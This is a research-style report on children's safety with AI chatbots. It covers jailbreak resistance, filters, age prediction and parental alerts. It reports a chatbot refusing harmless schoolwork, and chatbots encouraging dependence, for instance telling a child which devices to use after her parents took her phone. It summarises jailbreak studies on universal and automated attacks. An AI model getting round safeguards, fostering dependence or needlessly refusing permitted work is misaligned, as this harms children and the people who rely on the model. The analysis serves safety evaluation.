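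The same difference appears in open-weight models. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning length of 12 models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. But longer reasoning had little effect on how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% throughout.

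Longer reasoning can even do harm if users can read it. It may contain material that the final answer leaves out, and each additional step adds another chance of this. Wu and colleagues found that, for harmful requests, the share of reasoning that contained harmful material rose by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning grew longer. A chatbot might refuse to describe a dangerous challenge to a twelve-year-old but explain it in the reasoning shown above its reply. A company can prevent this by hiding the reasoning, at least from young users.

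These experiments gave the same model more time to think, whereas MinorBench and QH-Bench, where reasoning models did poorly, compared models with different training. A reasoning model may therefore start out less safe with children and still become safer when it thinks for longer. Products also limit how long a model can take, because a child talking to a toy will not wait a minute for each reply.

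### What a successful jailbreak yields

A jailbreak can make a model worse at its task, for example because a disguised request is harder to understand. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this effect shrinks as models improve, from a 33.1% loss of benchmark performance for the weakest Claude model they tested to a 7.7% loss for the strongest.

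A breach of a stronger model can be more serious, even if breaches become rarer. This matters most when the harm depends on expertise, as with technical instructions that a weak model would get wrong. Emotional harm depends less on capability, because a chatbot needs no expert knowledge to tell a ten-year-old that it is her only real friend or to agree that she should hide something from her parents. Weak models can do this too, and often do it without a jailbreak. An adult who wants help manipulating a child falls between these cases, since a stronger model could write more convincing messages and keep a false identity consistent.

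### What this means for children

No one has measured children's ability to jailbreak models in this way, and the requests in the capability-gap study were not about children. Putting a twelve-year-old's MMLU-Pro score into the formula would also make little sense, because questions about law and engineering don't measure how good a child is at getting round a chatbot's safeguards. The formula can suggest the direction of change, but it can't predict how many children will succeed.

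Safeguards should become harder for a child acting alone to get around, because each new model is likely to be better at recognising disguised requests, while the child's skill changes slowly. A trick that an eleven-year-old could come up with and use on a chatbot in 2023 is less likely to work on a leading model now, provided that the company has kept up its safety training.

But a child can use a method that someone more skilled has shared online. Many methods also work on more than one product. Zou and colleagues found that attacks that defeated the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and that models from the same company often shared weaknesses. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Companies can block a method once they know about it, so the danger to children depends partly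 on how quickly they act.

Another AI can also supply the skill. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, attacking models planned and carried out whole conversations from one set of instructions, with no further human help. Asking the target models directly almost never produced the most harmful kind of answer, so most of the attackers' success came from persistence. In a hypothetical case, the formula predicts that an attacker with a score of 0.40 would succeed about 2% of the time against a target with a score of 0.80, while a model with a score of 0.80 would succeed 31% of the time against the same target. A child would still have to find an AI willing to help, and might find it easier to switch to an app with weaker safeguards.

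Attackers' success rates change most for products that do not receive updates. If a talking toy's model scores 0.80 when a family buys it and the best publicly available attacking model scores 0.62, the attacker would succeed with 9% of harmful requests, according to the formula. If attackers reach 0.80 two years later and the toy still runs the same model, they would succeed with 31%, and an attacker scoring 0.898 would succeed with 64%. OpenAI's results point the same way, since a collection of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones.

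A four-year-old won't try to get around the toy's safeguards, but an older brother might do it for fun and leave her with the compromised toy. Updating the model would help only if the new one is also at least as safe in ordinary conversations, and KORA's results show that a company can't assume this.

Adults who want to harm children can circumvent safeguards more easily than children can. They can pay for the strongest model available to help with the attack and keep trying for weeks. Rising capability may therefore do more to protect a chatbot against curious thirteen-year-olds than against determined adults who want its help to deceive children.

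Resistance to jailbreaks also does not prevent the many failures that involve no attack. For example, a child who asks for advice about an older friend is not trying to make the model break a rule, which is what adversarial training teaches it to notice.

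## What makes some safeguards stronger than others

Today's leading models differ very widely in how well they resist attack, and capability is a poor guide to which resists best. The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023, attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and resources companies put into building and testing defences. Companies put more of that effort into some harms than others, and the harms they focus on most may not be the ones a child is likely to meet.

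### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests to the same model. They have found one for every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

Some safeguards have become much harder to break. In tests published in December 2025, testers asked two leading models, released six months apart, for help with biological misuse. An expert got past the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The newer model took over seven hours and required a new method. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended areas, so this comparison probably shows the upper end of recent progress. The times measure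 only how long it took to make each model comply, and a compliant answer could still be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies (2025) reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Attack time therefore varied about thirtyfold by type of request and tenfold by company, although Davies calls it a rough measure.

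Safeguards are also weaker on open-weight models, because users who have the model's files can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't repair copies that other people already have. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A small company that builds a talking toy on an open-weight model can still protect the model by controlling the server it runs on, but has to build and maintain that protection itself.

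Tests in 2026 also found that some safeguards were much stronger than others. In February AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared four leading models. FAR.AI sent the models several hundred thousand prompts and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

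That is at least a 240-fold difference between models that all rank among the most capable. FAR.AI credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. Every weakness it found was to a known type of attack for which defences already exist. But the prices are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools without much skill, and on some models an expert could find about ten times as many working methods.

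Davies's team has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their defences, so the institute is well placed to judge what made those defences stronger. Outsiders can't easily check the institute's explanation, because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety training, filters and testing.

### Two correlations that seem to conflict

The institute also directly compared models' capability, measured by a test of difficult science questions called GPQA, with their resistance to a selection of attacks from Zou and colleagues' public competition. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance, with an R² of 0.097. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a fitted line or curve accounts for using another. In the capability-gap study, Panfilov and colleagues reported an R² of 0.83 between a target's capability and its vulnerability, but the two experiments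 differed in several ways.

| | Panfilov and colleagues | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 22 language models without refusal training | People in a public competition |
| Task | Get answers to 50 harmful requests | Make AI agents break their rules |
| Models attacked | 29, from very small to leading | Mostly leading models |
| Models left out of the fit | Four early Llama models | None reported |
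| Capability test | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
| Measure of vulnerability | Highest success rate of any attacker | Average success rate of selected attacks |
| R² | 0.83 | 0.097 |

The range of models accounts for part of the disagreement. Height predicts success at basketball quite well in the general population but poorly among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If the spread of capability shrinks to a fraction u of what it was and nothing else changes, then roughly

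new R² = R²u² / (1 − R² + R²u²).

If R² starts at 0.83, narrowing the spread to a third of the original lowers it to 0.35. To lower it to 0.09, the spread would have to narrow to about a seventh of the original. The models in the competition probably varied more than that, so a narrower range is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The attackers also differed. The relation in the capability-gap study is strong largely because vulnerability dropped steeply once targets became more capable than the strongest attacking model. Skilled people may still be ahead of the models they attack in the ways that matter, in which case their attacks haven't yet started to fail more often. They also improve, and Davies says the institute's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have made progress.

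Panfilov and colleagues left out the four early Llama models, which were unusually resistant for their capability, and this strengthened the relation they found. The calculation therefore excludes the clearest cases in which a company's choices outweighed capability. They also gave every target model the same safety instructions, originally written for Llama 2, to compare the models on equal terms. This removed one of the differences between companies that would exist in real products.

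Different measures of vulnerability can also give different results. Suppose ten attacks each succeed 10% of the time against one model, while against another model nine always fail and one always works. The average success rate is 10% for both models, but the highest is 10% for the first and 100% for the second. The highest rate matters because a child may copy the working attack from a friend.

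The institute's figure is also imprecise. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and Davies notes that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust. If the comparison covered all 22 models in the competition, the 95% confidence interval would be −0.13 to 0.65, so the data would be compatible with no relation or with a moderately strong one.

The capability-gap study is good evidence that an attacker whose skill stays the same will do worse against much more capable models. The institute's result is good evidence against assuming that a leading model is well defended because it is capable. Neither result directly measures the effect of developers' safety efforts. To measure that, researchers would need companies' spending figures so they could compare equally capable models whose makers had spent different amounts on safety.

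### Size helps with some requests and not others

Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) tested models from eight companies in English, French and Spanish, and it separates jailbreaks from undisguised harmful requests. Model size had no meaningful correlation with resistance to jailbreaks. Which company made the model mattered far more. All of Anthropic's models resisted more than 75% of the attacks, while every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than half, and some as few as 27%. Giskard used only well-documented methods, so the companies could have prepared for them.

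Small models sometimes did better than large ones, but Giskard doesn't regard this as a real advantage. A small model may fail to understand a complicated roleplay or a coded message, and so turn down a request without recognising it as harmful. A toy company that chose a small model because of such a result would lose the protection when it upgraded to a model that could understand these prompts.

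Larger models and reasoning models did do better on undisguised requests. These included requests that might encourage disordered eating, drug misuse or dangerous practices, and conversations about self-harm and suicide. The fourteen-year-old footballer's question about how little she could eat is this kind of request. Phare therefore supports the optimistic argument when a child asks directly, but not when a child tries to get round the safeguards.

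In MinorBench and QH-Bench, unlike in Phare, reasoning models did worse than comparable models that answered directly. This is probably because those two tests compared open-weight models, whereas Phare also included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose makers have done more safety training. Even in Phare, two of Mistral's reasoning models did worse than its non-reasoning ones. Giskard, which developed Phare, warns that changes in training, not just reasoning, may have produced the improvements.

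### How filters keep up with models

A company can strengthen a product's safeguards without changing the main model by improving the filters that run alongside it. Some filters check a reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Checking everything carefully is expensive, so companies may check in two stages. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a fast filter that sends conversations about hacking or biology to a slower reasoning model, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks whether the reply breaks the rules. For some versions of GPT-5.6, another filter monitors the main model's internal calculations and can pause a reply that seems to be heading towards harmful content.

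The cost of two stages depends on how often the fast filter calls for the slow one:

added cost = cost of fast check + (share passed on × cost of slow check).

Suppose a product screens every conversation with a fast check that costs 1% as much to run as the main model, then sends conversations about hacking or biology to a slower check that costs 50% as much. If 4% of conversations involve those subjects, the checks add 1% + 0.04 × 50% = 3% to the running cost. If a companion app checks equally carefully for emotional dependence, and 60% of its conversations are about feelings or relationships, the added cost rises to 1% + 0.60 × 50% = 31%. Two-stage filtering is cheap for subjects that seldom come up, but it is expensive for emotional dependence because dependence develops in the conversations that companion apps exist to provide.

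The slow filter also checks only the conversations that the fast one flags. If the fast filter flags 95% of harmful conversations and the slow one identifies 90% of those, the pair catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Improving the slow filter cannot raise the total above 95%.

The UK AI Security Institute points out that a filter weaker than the model it monitors can miss messages, because the model may be able to process a language or code that the filter can't. A company that upgrades its chatbot may therefore have to upgrade the filter too, even if the filter worked perfectly with the old model. This partly supports the pessimistic argument, since keeping failures from increasing takes more work when the main model improves.

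Besides paying to run its filters, a company has to search for ways through them. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips, the equivalent of running one chip for about 80 years, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It says it will continue this testing after release.

Some useful protections for children take much less computing. KIDLlama, for example, took an estimated 30 to 40 chip-hours. That work didn't include defending the model against skilled attackers, so the two figures are for different jobs, but a small company without the resources for the larger job may still be able to do the smaller one.

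### Filters and a child's schoolwork

An up-to-date filter can still miss a problem that nobody trained it to find. Kong (2026) tested this in *Child Safety in Generative AI* with three versions of Llama Guard, a family of filters from Meta that anyone can download.

Kong began with advice from three organisations, including the American Psychological Association, and sorted the risks to children into six categories: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships. To check for gaps, Kong went through about 250 reported AI incidents. Most of the 90 relevant ones fitted the existing categories.

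The test covers only education. A language model wrote 65 harmful requests, five for each of 13 real incidents, and 65 harmless ones for comparison. Of the harmful requests, 37 involved academic dishonesty, such as asking for help to cheat in a maths test. The others concerned inaccurate knowledge, a lack of critical thinking, or stress about school.

The filters classified 67% to 72% of all requests correctly but caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful ones. The best filter therefore caught about 33 of the 65 harmful requests, missed about 32 and wrongly flagged about five harmless ones. If a homework app used it as the fast first stage, even a perfect second stage couldn't catch more than about half of such requests.

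Making a filter eight times as large, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, barely improved its ability to catch harmful requests. Kong describes a trend in which larger filters do better, since the 8-billion-parameter version had the best overall results, but the difference between catching 48% and 51% of 65 requests is only two requests.

A more convincing explanation is that Meta trained Llama Guard on a list of general safety risks, and such lists don't usually cover helping a pupil cheat. The test therefore doesn't show that the filters are poor at the job Meta designed them for. It also didn't measure how they handle grooming or self-harm, and all three filters are small by current standards. But it does show why an app maker can't assume that a well-known safety filter makes a product suitable for children.

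### Which harms get the effort

The published attack times do not cover emotional dependence, eating disorders or cheating, so we can only infer how well companies defend against these. They plausibly get far less dedicated defence than biological misuse does. If the same model can take five hours to break for one kind of request and 10 minutes for others, the extra layers cover only certain subjects. A chatbot might have refusal training, two filters and months of expert testing to stop it from helping with a biological weapon, but little more than refusal training to stop it from telling a lonely child that it will always be there.

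This division is understandable, because a biological attack could kill a great many people and few users have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with one. OpenAI says it designed GPT-5.6's safeguards around possible misuse in cybersecurity and biology. FAR.AI's comparison likewise covers chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats, so a company could do very well in it without doing anything about dependence.

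CAREBench gives the inference some support. Three of GPT-5.5's four worst categories concerned children using the AI themselves. The model failed 44% of prompts about emotional dependence and 39% of those involving serious mental illness, and it also did poorly when users treated it as a person.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also sorted the failures by kind, which helps to explain why some are easier to filter. In categories such as deception, malware and grooming, 58% to 76% of the bad answers contained something ready to use, like a manipulative script or working code. Sometimes the model declined the request and then offered a "safer" alternative that served the same purpose. Failures that deepened an unhealthy relationship appeared only in the categories covering children's relationships with AI and their mental health. In one of these, a child whose parents had taken away her phone asked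 the chatbot not to abandon her, and it told her which other devices she could use to reach it. A reply like that is harder to filter than code or a script because most of its sentences are just affectionate.

Some evidence also counts against the inference. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues say that existing work on child safety has concentrated on preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material, and AISI has described working with the British government and outside experts to prevent the creation and spread of such material. Companies and governments therefore don't neglect children in general. They seem to focus first on material that is illegal and has no acceptable use, and only later on harm that builds up through ordinary conversation.

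Some companies have begun to work on the less obvious harms too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, has separate sections on answers to users under 18 and on mental health conversations with simulated users who try to make the model fail. OpenAI's filter policies for teenagers also cover harmful body ideals. These are signs of dedicated effort, though a section in a safety document doesn't show how much work went into it.

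CAREBench also found weak safeguards on technical subjects, not just emotional ones. GPT-5.4 often failed on malware and cyber threats directed at children. One possible reason is that companies concentrate their strongest defences on attacks that could do enormous damage, so a request for help spying on one classmate may not trigger them. The UK institute has found that protection is uneven even within a single category, with models answering some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

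The inference is therefore strongest for emotional dependence and academic cheating. It is weaker for self-harm and eating disorders, which companies have worked on specifically, and wrong for child sexual abuse material.

Less effort may not be the only reason for the weaker results on dependence. Resistance to biological misuse improved fortyfold, but experts can largely agree on what a model must not say in that field. The same investment might achieve less on dependence, where a good answer has to be warm without becoming possessive. Still, the effect of SAFE-Teen's instructions on dependence suggests that even modest measures can help. Companies could probably make considerable progress before the difficulty of the problem became the main obstacle.

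The spread of capable models to smaller companies may be harder to deal with. The UK AI Security Institute observes that the cost of developing a model of any given capability has fallen quickly, and in 2025 it put open-weight models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A companion-app company with a handful of employees can soon offer conversations as fluent as those of last year's leading chatbot. It can download the model in an afternoon, but it doesn't get the testers, hosted filters or years of experience that made the original chatbot safer.

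## Recognising a child and alerting a parent

Age prediction and parental alerts both rely on software other than the model that writes the replies, and on company rules, staff and families. A new release can therefore improve a chatbot's answers without improving either safeguard.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

Users who give an age from 13 to 17 go straight into ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI estimates everyone else's age from their account history, which may include the general topics they talk about, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The estimate can change, so an account that has had adult settings for months can move to the teen version. Adults placed there by mistake prove their age to Persona, an outside company that asks for a selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

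A more capable classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) could learn more from the same account history. But a new account has little history, and teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in have no account. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked how well OpenAI detects these teenagers and those who give a false age.

The system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in early 2026 that the system had taken minors for adults about 12% of the time, and that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. That would be 12 million young people if the error rate applied to all of them, though many give their real age at sign-up. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who are stuck in teen mode and see the demand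 for proof of age as an invasion of privacy.

Without a better classifier, OpenAI can mistake fewer adults for teenagers only by mistaking more teenagers for adults, and vice versa. If ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and the system misjudges 1% of them, 9 million adults must either prove their age or accept a teenager's restrictions. A more accurate classifier could reduce both errors, which is a benefit of greater capability, but the company has to build it separately from the chatbot.

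### A week on adult accounts

The most thorough outside test of these safeguards is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Staff at the institute, which is part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched the teen version on 18 August and half afterwards. For most of the test, they used accounts registered to teenagers aged 13 to 17.

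To test age prediction, testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like much younger users. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after the testers said outright that they were 13.

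The chatbot itself acknowledged that the user was 13 and adjusted some of its replies, but the account remained an adult account. Telling a model a user's age improves its answers, but the account setting also controls things the chatbot doesn't, such as whether the user sees advertisements. The institute worries that parents who see replies suited to a 13-year-old will assume the teen protections are on.

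OpenAI says that it deliberately requires several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Until then, users get some extra protection, though less than in teen mode. The institute's test shows that a child can use an adult account for a week, and tell the chatbot her age, without the account switching to teen mode. Since a prediction can take two weeks, the accounts might have switched later.

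Waiting for more than one signal is sensible because a single signal can leave too much doubt. Suppose that 10% of accounts registered to adults belong to children, and that a child is 20 times as likely as an adult to write "I'm 13". (Adults write it too, for example in a story.) That message raises the odds that the user is a child from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. If the company requires 90% certainty, it will keep treating the user as an adult. A second, independent signal that is five times as common among children as among adults would raise the probability to 92%, and the company would then treat the user as a child.

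But at 69% the user is already more likely to be a child than an adult, and OpenAI said in January that it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure. The product could apply the full teen rules as soon as a user claims to be 13 and lift them later if other signals point to an adult. That wouldn't require a more capable model, since the chatbot had already recognised the claim. It would inconvenience some adults, such as novelists writing in a child's voice.

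### How an alert reaches a parent

According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews the cases it flags. If they see acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification.

This happens only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time, although the parent then receives a notice. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, alerts may not start until a few hours after linking.

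The chance that a parent learns of a crisis is roughly

share of families linked × share of crises detected × share that reviewers confirm.

Suppose 20% of families have linked accounts, the software detects 95% of crises, and reviewers confirm 90% of those detected. Parents would then learn of 17% of crises (0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90). Perfect detection would raise this only to 18%, whereas doubling the number of linked families would raise it to 34%. The real share of linked families is unknown outside OpenAI. Torney and Radesky note that most families don't benefit from parental controls on social media because they don't understand or adopt them.

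OpenAI's policy also limits what alerts cover. Its reviewers look for serious self-harm concerns and signs of disordered eating, while some alerts about violence follow a different process. Alerts about disordered eating apply only to ordinary chats, not to ChatGPT Work, which can run code and browse websites, or to Codex, the company's programming tool. This gives the pessimistic argument some support, because the company has added abilities without extending every safeguard to them.

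### An hour without an alert

The institute's testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account. They played four invented teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The danger was explicit from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

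Two accounts that the testers had used for weeks did produce alerts, two each. On the account tested before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. On the account tested after the launch, both alerts arrived within an hour of the testers raising the subject, but no more followed as the testers continued to discuss the same dangers. Psychiatrists had judged that 792 of the prompts sent to these two accounts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline. One alert can cover a whole conversation, so dividing the four alerts by the 792 prompts would not give a detection rate.

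The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without her parents getting an alert.

OpenAI offers a different explanation in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), saying that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. The company told the institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can start, and it updated a help page to mention the delay. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) writes on the institute's behalf that it also saw failures well after three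 hours.

OpenAI's objection weakens the test considerably, since an account linked for less than three hours could not have produced an alert however good the detection was. It doesn't explain the failures on accounts linked for longer. But the older accounts, the only ones that produced alerts, had been linked for weeks as well as having more history, so either difference could explain their alerts. To separate the two explanations, testers could link a set of new accounts, wait a day, give half of them a history of sensitive topics, and then hold the same conversation on each. Even then, outsiders couldn't tell whether the software had missed a conversation or a reviewer had dismissed it.

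The delay leaves a gap when a worried parent links accounts because something has gone wrong that evening. By comparison, when the institute tested mental health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

### Crisis answers before and after the launch

If no alert goes out, the chatbot's reply may be the only thing that directs a teenager to help. The institute used accounts registered to 13-year-olds to send 201 prompts, both before and after the launch, that its psychiatrists had marked in advance as warranting a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, with large differences between topics.

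| Topic | Named a hotline before | Named a hotline after |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

Referrals to a specific professional also fell, from 68% to 58%. The share of replies that offered any resource (a hotline, a professional or a general medical service) fell from 77% to 74%. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the margin of error for a change is about 9 points. The falls in hotline and professional referrals are just outside that margin, but the 3-point fall could easily be due to chance.

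The near disappearance of hotlines from answers about depression looks more like a deliberate change than a loss of ability. OpenAI may have decided to reserve hotlines for more immediate danger, though that wouldn't explain why they also became less common in answers about suicide and self-harm.

The replies improved in some respects. They encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of cases, up from 87%, and 83% of eating-disorder answers offered some kind of resource, up from 78%. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before. When asked questions like the fourteen-year-old footballer's, ChatGPT declined to name a minimum number of calories and told the user to speak to her mother and see a paediatrician.

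Replies were also about half as long, but on matched prompts their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth grade. Before the launch, nearly every crisis reply contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. A company might have good reason to cut questions if it wanted to stop its chatbot from prolonging conversations, but lose the useful ones too. The chatbot still ended some crisis replies with offers to keep talking.

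OpenAI disputes the decline in crisis support. According to Fried, the company says its larger-scale data show that it displayed more hotline resources to under-18s over the period. Both findings could be true, because teenagers' real conversations differ from the 201 test prompts, and the number of displays can rise if more teenagers raise the subject. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the share of crisis conversations in which it displayed a hotline, before and after the launch.

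The institute's comparison can't isolate the effect of teen mode either, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The institute also did not calculate how often its graders agreed, tested only in the United States, and left out voice conversations. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News notes.

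### Roleplay, friendship and homework

ChatGPT refused all the requests for romantic or sexual roleplay before and after the launch. It also generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. These are the clearest successes in the assessment, and they involve requests that a company can define fairly precisely.

ChatGPT kept to the boundary less reliably when the wording was less obvious. When a tester asked questions that assumed it was her boyfriend, without mentioning romance, it sometimes answered in that role. It also began some violent scenes immediately after saying it would not, or that it would keep them non-graphic. OpenAI's rules for young users prohibit first-person violent roleplay even when non-graphic.

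ChatGPT's replies about friendship hardly changed after the launch. The institute ran 168 prompts on this and related subjects before and after, and many answers were almost identical. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to the chatbot too much, it reassured her both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

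The new features did not stop ChatGPT from doing homework. When testers asked it to complete an assignment, a reminder about its tutoring mode appeared in 91% of runs, but it still completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% before the launch. Parents can schedule hours in which new chats start in tutoring mode, but a teenager can easily leave that mode. OpenAI told Axios that this flexibility is intentional, after consulting teenagers and education experts. A more capable model wouldn't change the outcome, because the product is working as designed.

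### Better answers with the same alerts

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study at the University of Texas, compared alerts with the quality of answers from older and newer models. It covered seven risk areas: physical harm, pornography, invasions of privacy, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware. An AI model wrote the opening prompts in a child's or teenager's voice, and an automated process revised each one up to 15 times to try to draw an unsuitable answer. People then entered the prompts on ChatGPT's website from a child's account with parental controls on, while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox.

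Physical harm produced the most alerts, and pornography and health advice produced some. No alerts arrived for invasions of privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware. This is probably due more to OpenAI's policy than to poor detection, since the company has never promised to tell parents about fraud or malware. A parent who doesn't know this may take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong.

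The current model gave fewer inappropriate answers than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which sometimes produced mild sexual content or fragments of dangerous health advice. This comparison is fairly persuasive because the older models did worse even on prompts the researchers had refined against the current one. Yet the alerts did not expand to the four areas that had none. The findings of Ersoz and colleagues are what one would expect if a company improved its model but left the system around it unchanged.

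The study also found that ChatGPT overblocked, refusing to help with harmless schoolwork on anatomy, historical texts that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. Refusals were most common when a question contained a word associated with a banned subject, even if the question was clearly educational. A more capable model or filter should help, because it can better distinguish a history essay from an insult. Parents were not told about these refusals, so a pupil who couldn't finish her biology homework had to explain the problem herself.

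The institute also found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although its experts had decided that none of the prompts warranted one. A teenager who often receives unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

The Texas study is weak evidence about how common these problems are. Its users were simulated, and no specialist in child development checked that the prompts sounded like real children. Ersoz and colleagues describe most results in words such as "low but non-zero" and give few numbers. The absence of alerts is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations each area included. If an area included 30 conversations, a true alert rate of up to about 10% could still have produced no alerts. With 300 conversations, the limit would be about 1%.

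### A million conversations

Accurate alerts are difficult even for a good classifier because few of teenagers' conversations with a chatbot involve a crisis. Suppose 1,000 out of one million conversations involve a real crisis, and the software catches 95% of those. It also wrongly flags a small share of the other 999,000.

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real crises flagged | 950 | 950 |
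| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 49% |
| Review time at five minutes each | 912 hours | 162 hours |

The share of flags that are correct is 950 / (950 + 9,990) for the first system and 950 / (950 + 999) for the second. If every flag went straight to a parent, the first system would needlessly frighten about ten out of every eleven families it alerted.

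Catching more crises hardly changes this. If the first system caught 99% instead of 95%, it would find 40 more teenagers in danger, but still only 9% of its flags would be right. A more capable classifier makes alerts more reliable mainly by reducing false alarms, which means telling a real threat from a horror story or a joke. OpenAI's *家長控制簡介* (2025), a Chinese-language version of the parental controls announcement, includes a July 2026 update that extends alerts to accounts banned for violent activity. OpenAI says it doesn't intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming or general anger, and software needs to understand context well to make those distinctions.

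Human review can remove most of the remaining false alarms. If reviewers confirm 90% of the real crises and dismiss 98% of the false alarms, parents receive 855 correct alerts and about 200 wrong ones from the first system, so 81% are correct, compared with 98% from the second. Reviewing the second system's flags also takes less than a fifth as much time, so an alert could arrive the same evening instead of days later. Alternatively, the company could keep the same number of reviewers and set the classifier to flag less obvious cases, catching some of the 50 teenagers it would otherwise miss.

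### Privacy and trust

A false alarm reduces a teenager's privacy even if no parent hears of it. In the example with 1% false alarms, reviewers look into 9,990 conversations in which nobody was in danger. Some would be about sexuality, family arguments or other subjects that a teenager chose to discuss with a machine because they expected no person to see the conversation. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% would keep about 9,000 of those conversations from being reviewed.

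OpenAI accepts some false alarms because it thinks alerting a parent is better than staying silent. It tells the parent only the type of concern and never shares the conversation. The institute wants alerts to include at least the time of the conversation, because a parent can't easily act on a warning without knowing whether it concerns last night or last week. Ersoz and colleagues propose giving parents short summaries of refusals and safety warnings as well. These would show parents which homework requests were wrongly blocked, but also more of what their children ask.

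A correct alert can do harm too. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could put a real child in her position at greater risk. A teenager who expects an alert may also unlink the accounts, switch to another app or say less. ChatGPT told one tester, whose account had parental notifications on, that it would not contact her parents. The chatbot itself doesn't contact anyone, but a teenager who later learned that her mother had received an alert would probably feel deceived. More accurate detection would make this more likely unless the company also changed what the chatbot tells users about alerts.

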